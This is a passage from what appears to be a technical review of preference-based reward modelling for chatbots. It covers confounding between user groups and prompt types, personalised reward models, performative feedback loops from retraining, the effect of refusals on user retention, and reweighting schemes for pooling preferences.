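The extra network, called the adversary, is there to remove a shortcut. During training, the objective and the type of prompt are correlated, so the shared representation may mix information about the prompt type with the features that really determine the reward. The Adversarial model discourages this with the following training goal:

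minimise over θ, w and maximise over φ: L_R(θ, w) − λ L_adv(θ, φ)

L_R is the usual loss for predicting people's choices, and L_adv is the adversary's loss for predicting the objective. Training adjusts the adversary's parameters, φ, to reduce L_adv. It adjusts the shared representation's parameters, θ, to reduce L_R and increase L_adv, so that the representation is useful for predicting choices but reveals little about the objective. The parameters of the two output networks, w, affect only L_R. λ controls the balance between the two losses, and the researchers set it to 1.

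Ideally, the representation would encode whether a response explains how to commit a crime, which affects the reward, but not whether the prompt resembles those in the provocative half of the data. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new comparisons.

| ρ | Inconsistent: Base | Inconsistent: Multihead | Inconsistent: Adversarial | Consistent: Base | Consistent: Multihead | Consistent: Adversarial |
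|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| 0.6 | 59.6 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 61.3 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 67.2 | 67.6 |
| 0.8 | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| 0.9 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| 1.0 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 68.4 |

At ρ = 1, all three models scored below 55 per cent accuracy on inconsistent examples, where guessing would give 50. The models received the objective as an input, but their training data never paired it with the other type of prompt, so the overlap condition failed. The Adversarial model did slightly worse than the Base model here, which suggests that a better design can't make up for missing data.

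A small share of inconsistent examples helps the Adversarial model much more than the other two. At ρ = 0.9, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training examples are inconsistent, and the Adversarial model's accuracy on such examples rises from 53.5 to 58.9 per cent. With the same data, the Multihead model gains 2.5 points and the Base model gains 1. Adversarial training therefore seems most useful when overlap is weak but not absent. At ρ = 0.5, where there is no confounding to remove, adversarial training adds less than a point to the Multihead model's accuracy.

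As ρ rises from 0.5 to 1, the Adversarial model gains 2.1 points on consistent examples but loses 10.2 on inconsistent ones. A developer who tested only on comparisons like those in the original dataset would conclude that the most confounded training data were the best.

Most of the 14.9-point gap at ρ = 1 seems to depend on the training data, but not all of it comes from confounding. Even at ρ = 0.5, the Adversarial model is 2.6 points less accurate on inconsistent examples than on consistent ones, about a sixth of that gap. Part of the reason may be that the labels on inconsistent examples are synthetic, while those on consistent examples came from crowdworkers.

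#### How far the result applies to real groups

The experiment is likely to exaggerate the problem because it replaces real groups of users with two assigned objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. These objectives sometimes conflict directly, whereas users with different tastes in length or tone would probably disagree less sharply. Such users' prompts would also overlap more than ordinary requests overlap with provocations.

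The experiment makes the problem easier in another respect, because the models are always given the objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that developers can't directly observe what real users want. A developer who had to infer a user's type from their prompts would reintroduce the same correlation. They also trained only small networks on top of a fixed language model, so the experiment doesn't show how a fully trained reward model would behave.

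Adversarial training also risks removing useful information when the type of prompt really does affect what people want. In the coding-and-advice example, everyone preferred shorter answers to coding questions, and group A sent most of those questions. An adversary could therefore easily predict a user's group from whether the prompt was about code. Training would then push the shared representation to drop that information, even though it explains why people chose the shorter answer. The preference loss would push the representation to keep it, and λ would determine which effect was stronger. To set λ well, a developer would need to know how much the prompt type itself affects preferences, which is hard to estimate from confounded data.

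### When two qualities usually occur together

A reward model can also go wrong when all users have the same preferences, if the qualities that affect their choices are strongly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with UltraFeedback, in which each response has scores from 0 to 5 for qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. They defined the reward as:

r = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following

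They used this formula to decide which response won each comparison, then trained ordinary reward models on the texts and the winners, but not the scores. To predict the winners, the models had to learn that following instructions counts three times as much as truthfulness. For example, a response that is 1 point better at following instructions beats one that is 2 points more truthful, because 0.75 × 1 is more than 0.25 × 2.

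The researchers made four training sets of 15,000 comparisons each. In one, a response's advantage in truthfulness was unrelated to its advantage in following instructions. In the others, the correlation between the two was 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They then tested each model on new comparisons with the same correlation, and on comparisons where the more truthful response was always worse at following instructions.

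| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% | 4.8 points |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% | 6.3 points |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% | 8.1 points |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% | 9.8 points |

Comparisons where the qualities conflict are harder even for the model trained on uncorrelated data, probably because the two rewards are often close. But the gap doubles as the correlation rises, while accuracy on familiar data hardly changes. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is closest to what a developer would get from the dataset as it stands.

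Accuracy falls because correlated features leave fewer informative pairs, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculated. Their formula gives about 30 per cent of pairs in conflict at a correlation of 0.6 and 14 per cent at 0.9. Some informative pairs therefore remain at 0.9, whereas the HH-RLHF experiment had none at ρ = 1.

### Traces of users in ordinary reward models

A reward model given no information about users may still pick up differences between them from the text. Verhoeven and colleagues studied what reward models memorise, and found that the models predicted less educated users' choices less well. They trained the same model on 25 different subsets of the users in PRISM and 25 of those in Community Alignment. They then compared how well the model predicted each choice when the training set included that user's data and when it did not. A large difference means the model memorised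 the choice instead of learning a general rule that predicts it.

In Community Alignment, user characteristics were the second most important group of features for explaining memorisation, mainly because of this same less educated group, most of whom were recruited in the second wave. The reward models had no record of education or recruitment wave, so Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences. Since the group's topics were not unusual, any trace in the prompts must lie in something subtler, such as wording.

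In PRISM, the most important factor was which of the 21 language models had written each response. Reward models learned to recognise the style of the models that people usually preferred, and had to memorise the cases where someone chose differently. This would add to a composition effect if some users saw stronger models on certain topics. The researchers note that their results are associations and don't show how a reward model computes its score.

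### Do personalised reward models learn tastes or topics?

A personalised reward model gives the same response different scores for different users, based on their earlier choices or other information about them. If it predicts choices better than a pooled model, it may have learned what each person likes, but it may also have learned that one person usually asks about medicine and another about software, and adjusted its scores to suit those subjects. In the example of A and B, the two kinds of model were almost equally accurate on people's own prompts and differed greatly in accuracy only on randomly assigned ones. A study therefore has to vary the user and the prompt separately to find out which one a model relies on.

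Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, varied the user while keeping the prompts and responses fixed. Their reward for user u is:

r(x, y; u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δᵤ)

Here e(x, y) is a list of numbers, taken from an existing reward model, that represents the prompt and response. V contains several directions along which rewards can vary, w̄ gives the weights that all users share, and δᵤ gives the differences between user u's weights and the shared ones. Setting every δᵤ to zero turns the personalised model into a pooled one.

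The researchers predicted each user's held-out choices twice, once with that user's own weights and once with those of another user picked at random. Accuracy was about the same either way on both PRISM and Community Alignment. Their full model was about 3 points more accurate on Community Alignment than the existing reward model, but the whole gain came from the shared weights. Removing the personal weights changed accuracy by −0.07 points, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

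To check that their method could detect personal tastes, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known preferences, all of whom judged the same responses. Users disagreed about 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single set of weights for all users predicted 52 per cent of the choices, while personal weights predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, a user's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another user's. Topics can't explain this advantage, because every artificial user saw the same topics. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, so PRISM has enough comparisons per person to reveal a strong, simple taste.

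A user's own weights showed no advantage on the real data, so there is no personal gain for either tastes or topics to explain. A gain would have been hard to interpret, because each person's held-out comparisons came from their own conversations. Weights fitted to someone's medical prompts, for example, might have done better only because they were better at scoring medical answers.

People may still have personal tastes that this model can't express. It applies the same weights to all of a user's prompts, so it may miss that someone likes long explanations of history but short explanations of code. The real tastes may also be weaker than the artificial ones. A lack of data seems unlikely to be the whole reason, since limiting the Community Alignment analysis to the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons didn't produce a gain either. For new users, adjusting the weights after five comparisons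 made predictions about 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone.

Such models can easily fit the comparisons they have seen. In tests by Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe, an earlier personalised method, reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on the training data but only 61 per cent on new comparisons, about 3 points below the existing reward model with no personalisation. LoRe's developers had published higher figures, but Eldagla and colleagues, who corresponded with them, report that a bug in the data-preparation software had affected those results.

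#### Personalised responses to the same prompt

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back about two years later to test personalised language models. Each participant wrote a new prompt and saw responses from four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model, and the second was the same model after DPO training on everyone's PRISM choices. For the third, the training also produced an embedding, a set of numbers representing each user. The fourth received a written description of the user instead of extra training.

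| Model | Picked as the best first response |
|---|---|
| Trained with a personal embedding | 31.8% |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% |
| Ordinary Llama | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% |

The personal embedding's lead over pooled training was small (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). After longer conversations, the two models were about equally likely to rank first, though people rated the personalised one 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

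Differences in what people asked can't explain this lead, because all four models answered the same prompt. But the experiment doesn't show what the personal embeddings contain. An embedding that recorded someone's favourite subjects might improve the answers as much as one that recorded their tastes. The researchers could test this by also generating a response to each prompt with the embedding of another participant who asks about similar subjects. If people still preferred the response made with their own embedding, tastes would be the more likely explanation.

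The pooled model also did better than the ordinary one. It seems to have learned mainly that people in general choose longer answers. The trained models wrote first responses that were about 71 characters longer than those of the other models, and each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed much of the pooled model's advantage. The model may also have learned to match its answers to the people who typically send each kind of prompt, but its advantage was about the same in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which were not one of the original PRISM categories.

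Some personalisation methods are designed for data in which topic shortcuts would be easier to rule out. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), for example, represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of shared reward functions and assumes that several users judge every prompt. If the developer also assigns the prompts without regard to who the users are, a model cannot infer a person's tastes from their topics, so it can predict their individual choices only by learning what they like.

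## How does deployment change what each group asks?

People change what they ask a chatbot as they find out what it can do. Someone who gets working code may bring it more programming questions, and someone who gets poor advice may stop asking for advice or stop using the product. If the developer trains on users' comparisons, these changes affect the next model through a loop:

1. The developer releases a model.
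2. Users try it and learn which requests it handles well.
3. They send more of those requests and fewer of the others, or they leave.
4. The product collects comparisons on the prompts that users now send, with responses from the new model.
5. The developer trains the next model on these comparisons and releases it.

The prompt distribution therefore depends on the deployed policy, and we can write it as P(x | u, πₜ), where πₜ is the policy available in period t. A group's win rates can change after an update because its users send different prompts, even if every user would still make the same choice between the same two responses.

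In the coding-and-advice example, both groups pick the longer response 30 per cent of the time on coding and 80 per cent on advice. Suppose each group starts with half its prompts on each type, so both have an overall rate of 55 per cent. An update then makes the chatbot much better at the kind of coding that group A does. Coding rises to 80 per cent of A's prompts, while B's mix stays the same. A's overall rate falls to 40 per cent, as in the original example, and B's stays at 55 per cent.

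A developer who tracked these rates would see A's apparent preference for long answers fall by 15 points just after the update, entirely because the mix of A's prompts had changed.

A also loses influence over how the next model gives advice. If each group supplies 1,000 comparisons, A's advice comparisons fall from 500 to 200 while B's stay at 500. A's share of all advice comparisons, which is its weight on advice under naive pooling, drops from 50 to 29 per cent. This matters only if the groups want different advice.

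### Fewer questions, fewer users or fewer votes

A's share of the advice comparisons could also shrink for other reasons. The number of comparisons from type u on prompt x in period t is:

Nₜ(u) × P(x | u, πₜ) × cₜ(x, u)

Here Nₜ(u) is the total number of prompts that users of type u send, which falls when some of them leave. P(x | u, πₜ) describes what the remaining users ask, and cₜ(x, u) is the fraction of those prompts on which the product collects a comparison. The table changes one of these quantities at a time for group A, while group B always supplies 500 comparisons of each prompt type.

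| What happens to A | A's coding comparisons | A's advice comparisons | A's overall rate | A's share of advice comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 500 | 500 | 55% | 50% |
| Users ask more about coding | 800 | 200 | 40% | 29% |
| 60 per cent of users leave | 200 | 200 | 55% | 29% |
| The product collects votes on only 40 per cent of advice prompts | 500 | 200 | 44% | 29% |

A's weight on advice falls to 29 per cent in all three cases. A's overall rate stays at 55 per cent after the departures, so a developer who watched only overall rates would miss them. When the product collects fewer votes on advice, A's overall rate falls to 44 per cent, although A's users ask the same things as before. This could happen if the developer moved advice to a voice mode that has no screen for voting.

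The comparisons alone can't show which change took place. The developer also needs to know how many people are active, what they ask when the product doesn't request a vote, and how often it requests one. Following the same people over time helps, because a group's average mix of prompts can change when new programmers join, even if existing users keep asking the same things.

### Will repeated retraining settle down?

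Predictions sometimes change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such cases. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears after a developer deploys a model with parameters θ. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data follows this rule:

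θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(Z; θ) on data Z from D(θₜ)

Each model is the best fit to the data the previous model helped produce. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helps produce gives the same model. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data it would help produce.

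A stable model is not always optimal. In a version of the coin-flip example, a model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θ, and the prediction changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, because the event then happens 75 per cent of the time. If the model predicts 83 per cent, the event happens only 77 per cent of the time, but the squared error is slightly lower because the outcome is less uncertain than under the stable prediction.

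Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever.

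The coding-and-advice example shows what a stable model can mean for groups that disagree. Suppose A picks the longer response on 70 per cent of advice prompts and B picks it on 40 per cent. Before the coding update, each group sends 500 advice comparisons, so the longer response wins 55 per cent of them. The update reduces A's advice comparisons to 200. In each later round, A sends 10 fewer than 200 for every percentage point the previous round's pooled rate was below 55, because the advice suits A less well.

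| Training round | A's advice comparisons | A's share of advice comparisons | Longer response wins on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 500 | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 200 | 29% | 48.6% |
| 2 | 136 | 21% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 114 | 19% | 45.6% |
| Eventually | 100 | 17% | 45.0% |

The loop settles at 100 comparisons from A and a pooled rate of 45 per cent. Retraining then changes nothing, and the reward model correctly predicts how often the longer response wins. But it favours short advice, which A's users mostly dislike, and they have largely stopped asking for advice. If A instead sent 20 fewer comparisons for every point, it would send 71 in round 2 and none in round 3. The overlap condition would then fail, and it would be impossible to learn from later comparisons what advice A wants.

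In some models of performative prediction, deployment changes outcomes but not inputs, an assumption that *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls outcome performativity. Here the inputs change because A sends different prompts, while each person's judgement of a given prompt stays the same. The pooled judgement of advice still moves from 55 to 45 per cent because different people now supply it, and to a developer who doesn't know who voted, the outcome seems to have changed.

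The guarantee that retraining converges is less useful for chatbots than the idea of stability. The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a single bowl, which large neural networks don't have. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but what users ask may lag behind changes in the model. Users may take months to discover what a new model does well, and those who remember a bad answer may avoid a topic long after the model has improved.

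### When badly served users leave

In the loop above, A's users stay but stop asking for advice. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens when people leave altogether. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes each round as follows:

λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

Here Rₖ is the group's average loss under the current model, ν is the share of users who stay (which falls as Rₖ rises), and bₖ is the number of new users. The developer retrains each round to minimise the average loss over all current users, so a shrinking group gets less and less weight.

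Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this can make an initially fair model unfair. In one of their examples, two groups want the values −1 and 1, the model gives everyone the same number, and a user's loss is the squared distance between that number and the value they want. If the groups are the same size, 0 minimises the average loss, and every user has a loss of 1. If ν, the fraction of users who stay, is e^(−loss), 37 per cent of each group stays.

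Suppose chance then gives one group 60 per cent of the users. The model moves 0.2 towards what that group wants, which reduces that group's loss to 0.64 and raises the other's to 1.44. As a result, 53 per cent of the larger group stays but only 24 per cent of the smaller one. The imbalance grows each round until the model gives the larger group almost exactly what it wants.

A simulation with a simple classifier showed the same pattern. The classifier was initially highly accurate for both groups, and both gained 1,000 new users per round, but after 500 rounds the data contained almost no examples from one group.

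This theory covers changes in who uses a system, because in it each group's requests stay the same and only the group's size varies. It can also describe a change in what people ask if we treat A's advice requests as the "group" that shrinks. But Hashimoto and colleagues assumed that users leave when their losses rise, and their evidence from real people is indirect. They had Mechanical Turk workers copy tweets in African-American or Standard American English using different autocomplete systems, then asked the workers whether they would keep using those systems.

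The study used 1,000 responses to simulate how the groups would grow or shrink. Simulated retention in the African-American English group was about 70 per cent with ordinary training and 85 per cent with a method that gives more weight to large losses. Nobody in the study left a product, and the workers copied assigned tweets rather than writing in their own dialect.

### What recommender systems add

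Recommender systems, which suggest things such as films or products, often learn from choices that their own suggestions have influenced. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call this algorithmic confounding. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences and compared six systems, including one that recommended at random and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy. They measured how similarly two users behaved by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed.

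When the recommendation systems trained only once, similar users briefly behaved more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the difference then disappeared. When the systems retrained at every step, their behaviour kept growing more similar, except under random recommendations. Users didn't benefit more as a result, and those who benefited least tended to have the most homogenised behaviour.

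Because the simulated preferences never changed, the recommendations alone caused the extra similarity. An analyst with only the consumption records might have concluded that people's tastes had converged. The same mistake is possible with a chatbot, but the mechanism is weaker because users write their own prompts, whereas a recommender chooses which items people see. A chatbot affects those prompts only indirectly, through its responses, unless it suggests questions.

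Algorithmic confounding can also bias tests of new models. Chaney and colleagues warn that data from a deployed system favour new systems that resemble it, and *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) treats the deployed system as a confounder. Suppose one reward model predicts 80 per cent of A's choices correctly on coding and 60 per cent on advice, while another predicts 65 and 75 per cent. Both score 70 per cent on A's original mix of prompts. Once coding rises to 80 per cent of A's prompts, the first model scores 76 per cent and the second 67 per cent. The developer would probably pick the first model, and its strength in coding might encourage A to ask for even less advice.

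### How use of Claude has changed

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. A program sorts samples of conversations into categories without showing researchers the individual transcripts. The table compares figures for Claude.ai, the consumer product, from two 2026 editions, one covering use up to November 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and the other covering use in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

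| Period | Category | Change in share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| March to November 2025 | Computing and mathematical tasks | 40% to 34% |
| January to November 2025 | Education tasks | 9% to 15% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Coursework | 19% to 12% |
| November 2025 to February 2026 | Personal use | 35% to 42% |

These changes are large enough to cause noticeable composition effects, but their causes are less clear. In September 2025, Anthropic noted that use was changing alongside better models, new features and a broader range of customers. Any of these could have contributed, but only the first two would support the idea that deployment changes what people ask.

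The share of Claude conversations in which users hand over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then fell to 32 per cent in November. Anthropic suggests that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more interactively. That would be an effect of deployment, but the report's data cannot establish this because they compare different periods and include no group of users without the features.

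Anthropic cites student holidays and an influx of casual users to explain the winter changes. If students had asked for less coursework help and all other use had stayed the same, personal use would have risen only from 35 to 38 per cent. It rose to 42 per cent, so the holidays alone can't explain the increase, although new users could account for some of the rest.

Some coding work also moved from Claude.ai to Anthropic's developer API, which its coding tool, Claude Code, uses. Anyone collecting comparisons only on Claude.ai would lose those prompts, even if programmers were asking for more code overall. The size of this shift is uncertain, since Anthropic puts computing and mathematical tasks at 35 per cent of Claude.ai conversations in February, about the same as in November.

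Experienced Claude users ask for different things than newcomers do. People who had signed up a year earlier devoted 38 per cent of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 44 per cent for the newest users. The experienced users may have learned to use Claude for work, but Anthropic notes that early adopters may have been different from the start, and that people who stopped using Claude are missing from the data. Following the same people from the day they joined, and recording who left, would separate these explanations.

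Other changes have nothing to do with the model. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that personal use rose from about 35 per cent of chat and office-task conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The weekend rise is about twice as large as the rise in personal use between November and February, but the June figures come from a new data system and aren't directly comparable with those in earlier editions.

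Calendar events and deployment can also affect prompts at the same time. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models the data as a weighted combination of a response to the deployed model and an outside change. An analyst who ignored the outside change could attribute a rise in tax questions near the filing deadline to a model released that week.

### How refusals affect what happens next

Users also leave for reasons other than a model's mistakes. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) points out that people may stay with a voice-recognition system if it identifies them correctly, but with a lender if it approves their loans. A chatbot can similarly lose users by refusing a request, even when the refusal is appropriate.

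Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured this effect in conversations with 15 models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer an almost identical one in another. Kireyev compared how often users wrote again when the first reply was a refusal and when it was an answer, adjusting for the prompt's content and its score on an automatic test for risky material. In seven of the 13 model-dataset combinations with precise estimates, a refusal lowered the user's chance of continuing by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

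The adjustment changed the results substantially for some models. With Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap shrank to 3 points after adjustment and was no longer statistically clear. People who sent risky prompts tended to stop early whether or not the model refused. Much of the unadjusted gap therefore came from differences in prompts rather than from the refusals.

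A refusal by the same fixed version of GPT-4o reduced continuation by 7.6 points in a sample of WildChat's general traffic and by 2.9 points in a sample with additional risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the effect of a refusal depends partly on the users. But the samples may also differ in what people asked, so the gap doesn't show that different people react differently to the same refusal.

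These results support one step of the loop, in which a response can change whether a user sends another prompt. Suppose 50 of 100 users would have continued after an answer. If a refusal reduces that by 7.6 percentage points, about 42 continue, and the product loses roughly 15 per cent of the comparisons it could have collected on the next prompt. Kireyev didn't measure whether these people came back another day, changed the subject or left the service. A refusal may also lead users to persist. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, users retried or escalated the request in 78 per cent of the non-empty messages they sent after a refusal.

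### From conversations to the next model

Developers can also train models on ordinary conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used WildChat to train a version of Meta's Llama. When a user asked for changes to a response, the researchers had a model revise it and treated the revision as better than the original. They also had a reward model rank several responses using a description of the user's apparent preferences. Models trained with these methods followed instructions and personalised their responses better than the baselines did.

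The researchers kept only users with enough conversation history and meaningful feedback, so people who quickly gave up were less likely to influence the result. They also recognise that their data depend on what current models can do. For example, they expect people to give more feedback if they know that a model will learn from it.

This experiment covers how users' behaviour shapes a new model, but not how the new model then affects users' behaviour. The researchers took conversations from a fixed archive of people talking to OpenAI's models and replaced those models' responses with ones from Llama. They didn't release the trained models to the same community and collect another round of data.

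None of these studies demonstrates the full loop in preference training, and no other published study seems to. A developer could test for the loop by releasing an update to a random half of the users in each group and comparing what the two halves then ask. Holidays and tax deadlines would affect both halves equally, so they would not explain a difference between them. The developer could then train a separate model on each half's preference comparisons, release both models to new random samples of users, and see whether the difference in prompts grows, shrinks or disappears.

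## What can replace naive pooling?

On each prompt, naive pooling gives each group influence in proportion to its share of the comparisons. Every correction assumes some answer to how much influence each group should have, so a developer must decide that before choosing a replacement. Developers can use data to compare the effects of each answer, but not to determine which one is right.

The medical example shows how much this choice matters. Whatever the subject, type A users pick the technical answer over the plain one 80 per cent of the time, and type B users do so 30 per cent of the time. The two types send equal numbers of prompts, but type A sends 90 per cent of the medical prompts and 10 per cent of the rest.

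### Whose preferences should count on each prompt?

The developer could weight people by how often they send a prompt, since they receive the answers. If the goal is to maximise the total reward that users get from answers to their own prompts, type u's rewards on prompt x count in proportion to P(u | x). Naive pooling uses the same weights if the product collects comparisons at the same rate from everyone. Pooling is therefore roughly right for this goal, and the developer may only need to correct for people who vote unusually often.

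Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight each type's rewards by its share of the users and keep that weight the same on every prompt. Two equally common types then count equally on medical prompts, even if users of one type rarely send any. They argue that any other weighted average would treat people unequally and need a strong justification.

Chakraborty and colleagues start from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Their approach, known as max-min, learns a reward function for each group, then looks for the policy that makes the worst-off group's reward as high as possible.

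To compare these targets, we need a measure of how well a policy serves each type. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, measure a person's gain over a model that picks between two responses at random:

gain = average over prompts of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] × [probability that the model gives y − ½]

In the medical example, the technical answer's reward is 1.39 higher than the plain answer's for A and 0.85 lower for B. Wojtowicz and colleagues average over the same set of prompts for everyone. The last two columns of the table show averages computed this way, and the table also gives each type's average over its own prompts.

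| Target | Resulting policy | A, own prompts | B, own prompts | A, all prompts | B, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights follow prompt frequency | Technical on medical prompts, plain on the rest | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal weights on every prompt | Technical on everything | 0.69 | −0.42 | 0.69 | −0.42 |
| Highest gain for the worst-off type, on own prompts | Technical on 84 per cent of medical prompts, plain on the rest | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.11 | 0.07 |

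Over people's own prompts, frequency weights produce a total gain of 0.89 and equal weights 0.27. Over all prompts, the totals are 0 and 0.27. Equal weights are therefore better only if the developer cares how B would judge answers to questions that B seldom asks. The developer may have good reason to care, because B's users may ask more medical questions in future. They may also have stopped asking because earlier answers were poor, in which case frequency weights would reduce B's influence because the product had served B badly.

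In this example, max-min raises B's gain by only about 0.01 compared with frequency weights, and lowers A's by 0.20. The case for max-min is stronger when a majority would otherwise impose a real loss, as A does on B under equal weights. Wojtowicz and colleagues also allow a compromise, in which the developer maximises the total gain but limits how much any person or group may lose. Max-min is a special case of this rule.

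Max-min also faces a technical objection. Shirali and colleagues prove that only a weighted average of the types' rewards, possibly plus a constant, ranks responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the choices. Choices depend only on differences in reward, so adding 1 to all of B's rewards changes none of B's predicted choices. Suppose A's rewards are 1.39 for the technical answer and 0 for the plain one, while B's are 0 and 0.85. The lowest reward is then 0 for both answers. Adding 1 to B's rewards makes the technical answer the max-min choice, while adding 1 to A's instead makes it the plain one. The average ranks the technical answer first in all three cases.

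Measuring gains against a random choice avoids this problem because the formula uses only differences in reward. But the developer has to defend random choice as the baseline. Shirali and colleagues describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people.

#### Is a prompt evidence of a preference?

One argument for frequency weights is that what people ask is evidence of what they want. Someone who asks about medicine every day has shown that medical answers matter to them, and a method that ignores how often they ask discards useful information.

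B users' rare medical prompts show that they seldom need medical answers, but not which of two medical answers they would pick when they do need one. Prompt frequency is a sensible guide to which subjects a developer should improve first, but the choice of answer style depends on how people judge the same pair of responses.

Prompts can still contain direct evidence of the style a user wants. A user who writes "explain this simply" has stated a preference, and the model can follow it without knowing the user's type. A long history of specialist questions may also suggest that someone is an expert, but a developer who uses that history to predict a preference should check the prediction against choices that similar people made on shared prompts.

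#### Serving groups separately

Much of this conflict disappears if the product can give different answers to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) study products that have some account information about each user, such as saved settings. Their algorithm learns one policy whose answers depend on which groups a user belongs to, and groups may overlap. It needs only one comparison per person.

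The algorithm guarantees each group a fraction of the average benefit the group would get from the best policy that gives everyone the same mix of responses. With enough data, this fraction depends on how reliably people pick the response they like more. On the paper's scale, it is about 92 per cent when reliability is 1 and 39 per cent when it is 5. More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because they carry less information about how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

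In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the best uniform policy would have given the worst-served group 1.08 times the benefit of the learned policy. The ratio was 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix.

The analysis covers one prompt at a time, so it doesn't address groups that ask different things. The main term in its error is also larger for smaller groups, in proportion to one over the square root of the group's share of the sample. If the developer sampled medical users without balancing the groups, and A supplied 90 per cent and B 10 per cent, this term would be three times as large for B as for A. Personalisation therefore avoids a single compromise, but the developer still needs comparisons from B on medical prompts.

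### Reweighting the comparisons

If the developer knows each person's type, the simplest correction is to change how much each comparison counts in training. The weight for type u on prompt x is:

w(u, x) = ω(u) / P(u | x)

Here ω(u) is the type's target share of influence, and P(u | x) is its actual share of the comparisons. For A and B to have equal influence on medical prompts, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. In 100 comparisons, A's 90 then have a total weight of 50, as do B's 10. The weighted rate for the technical answer is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55 per cent. On other prompts the weights swap and the rate is again 55 per cent, so the false difference between medical and other prompts disappears.

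Reweighting also works for the frequency target when a product collects votes unevenly. If the product requests votes on only 40 per cent of A's advice prompts but on all the remaining prompts, a weight of 2.5 on A's advice votes restores A's proper share.

The price is noise. Half of the estimate for medical prompts now depends on ten people, and one B user who changes their mind moves it by 5 points. Survey statisticians summarise this loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would be about as informative:

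effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the medical example, the effective sample size is 100² / (90 × 0.56² + 10 × 5²), or about 36. When the target weights two prompt types equally, the formula simplifies to 4s(1 − s) × N, where s is one type's share of the N comparisons.

| A's share of 100 comparisons | B's weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
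| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 75% | 2 | 75 |
| 90% | 5 | 36 |
| 99% | 50 | 4 |
| 100% | Undefined | 0 |

Capping large weights makes the estimate less variable but moves it further from the target. Capping B's weight at 2 raises the effective sample size to about 72, but the estimated rate becomes 66 per cent, about halfway between the pooled 75 and the intended 55.

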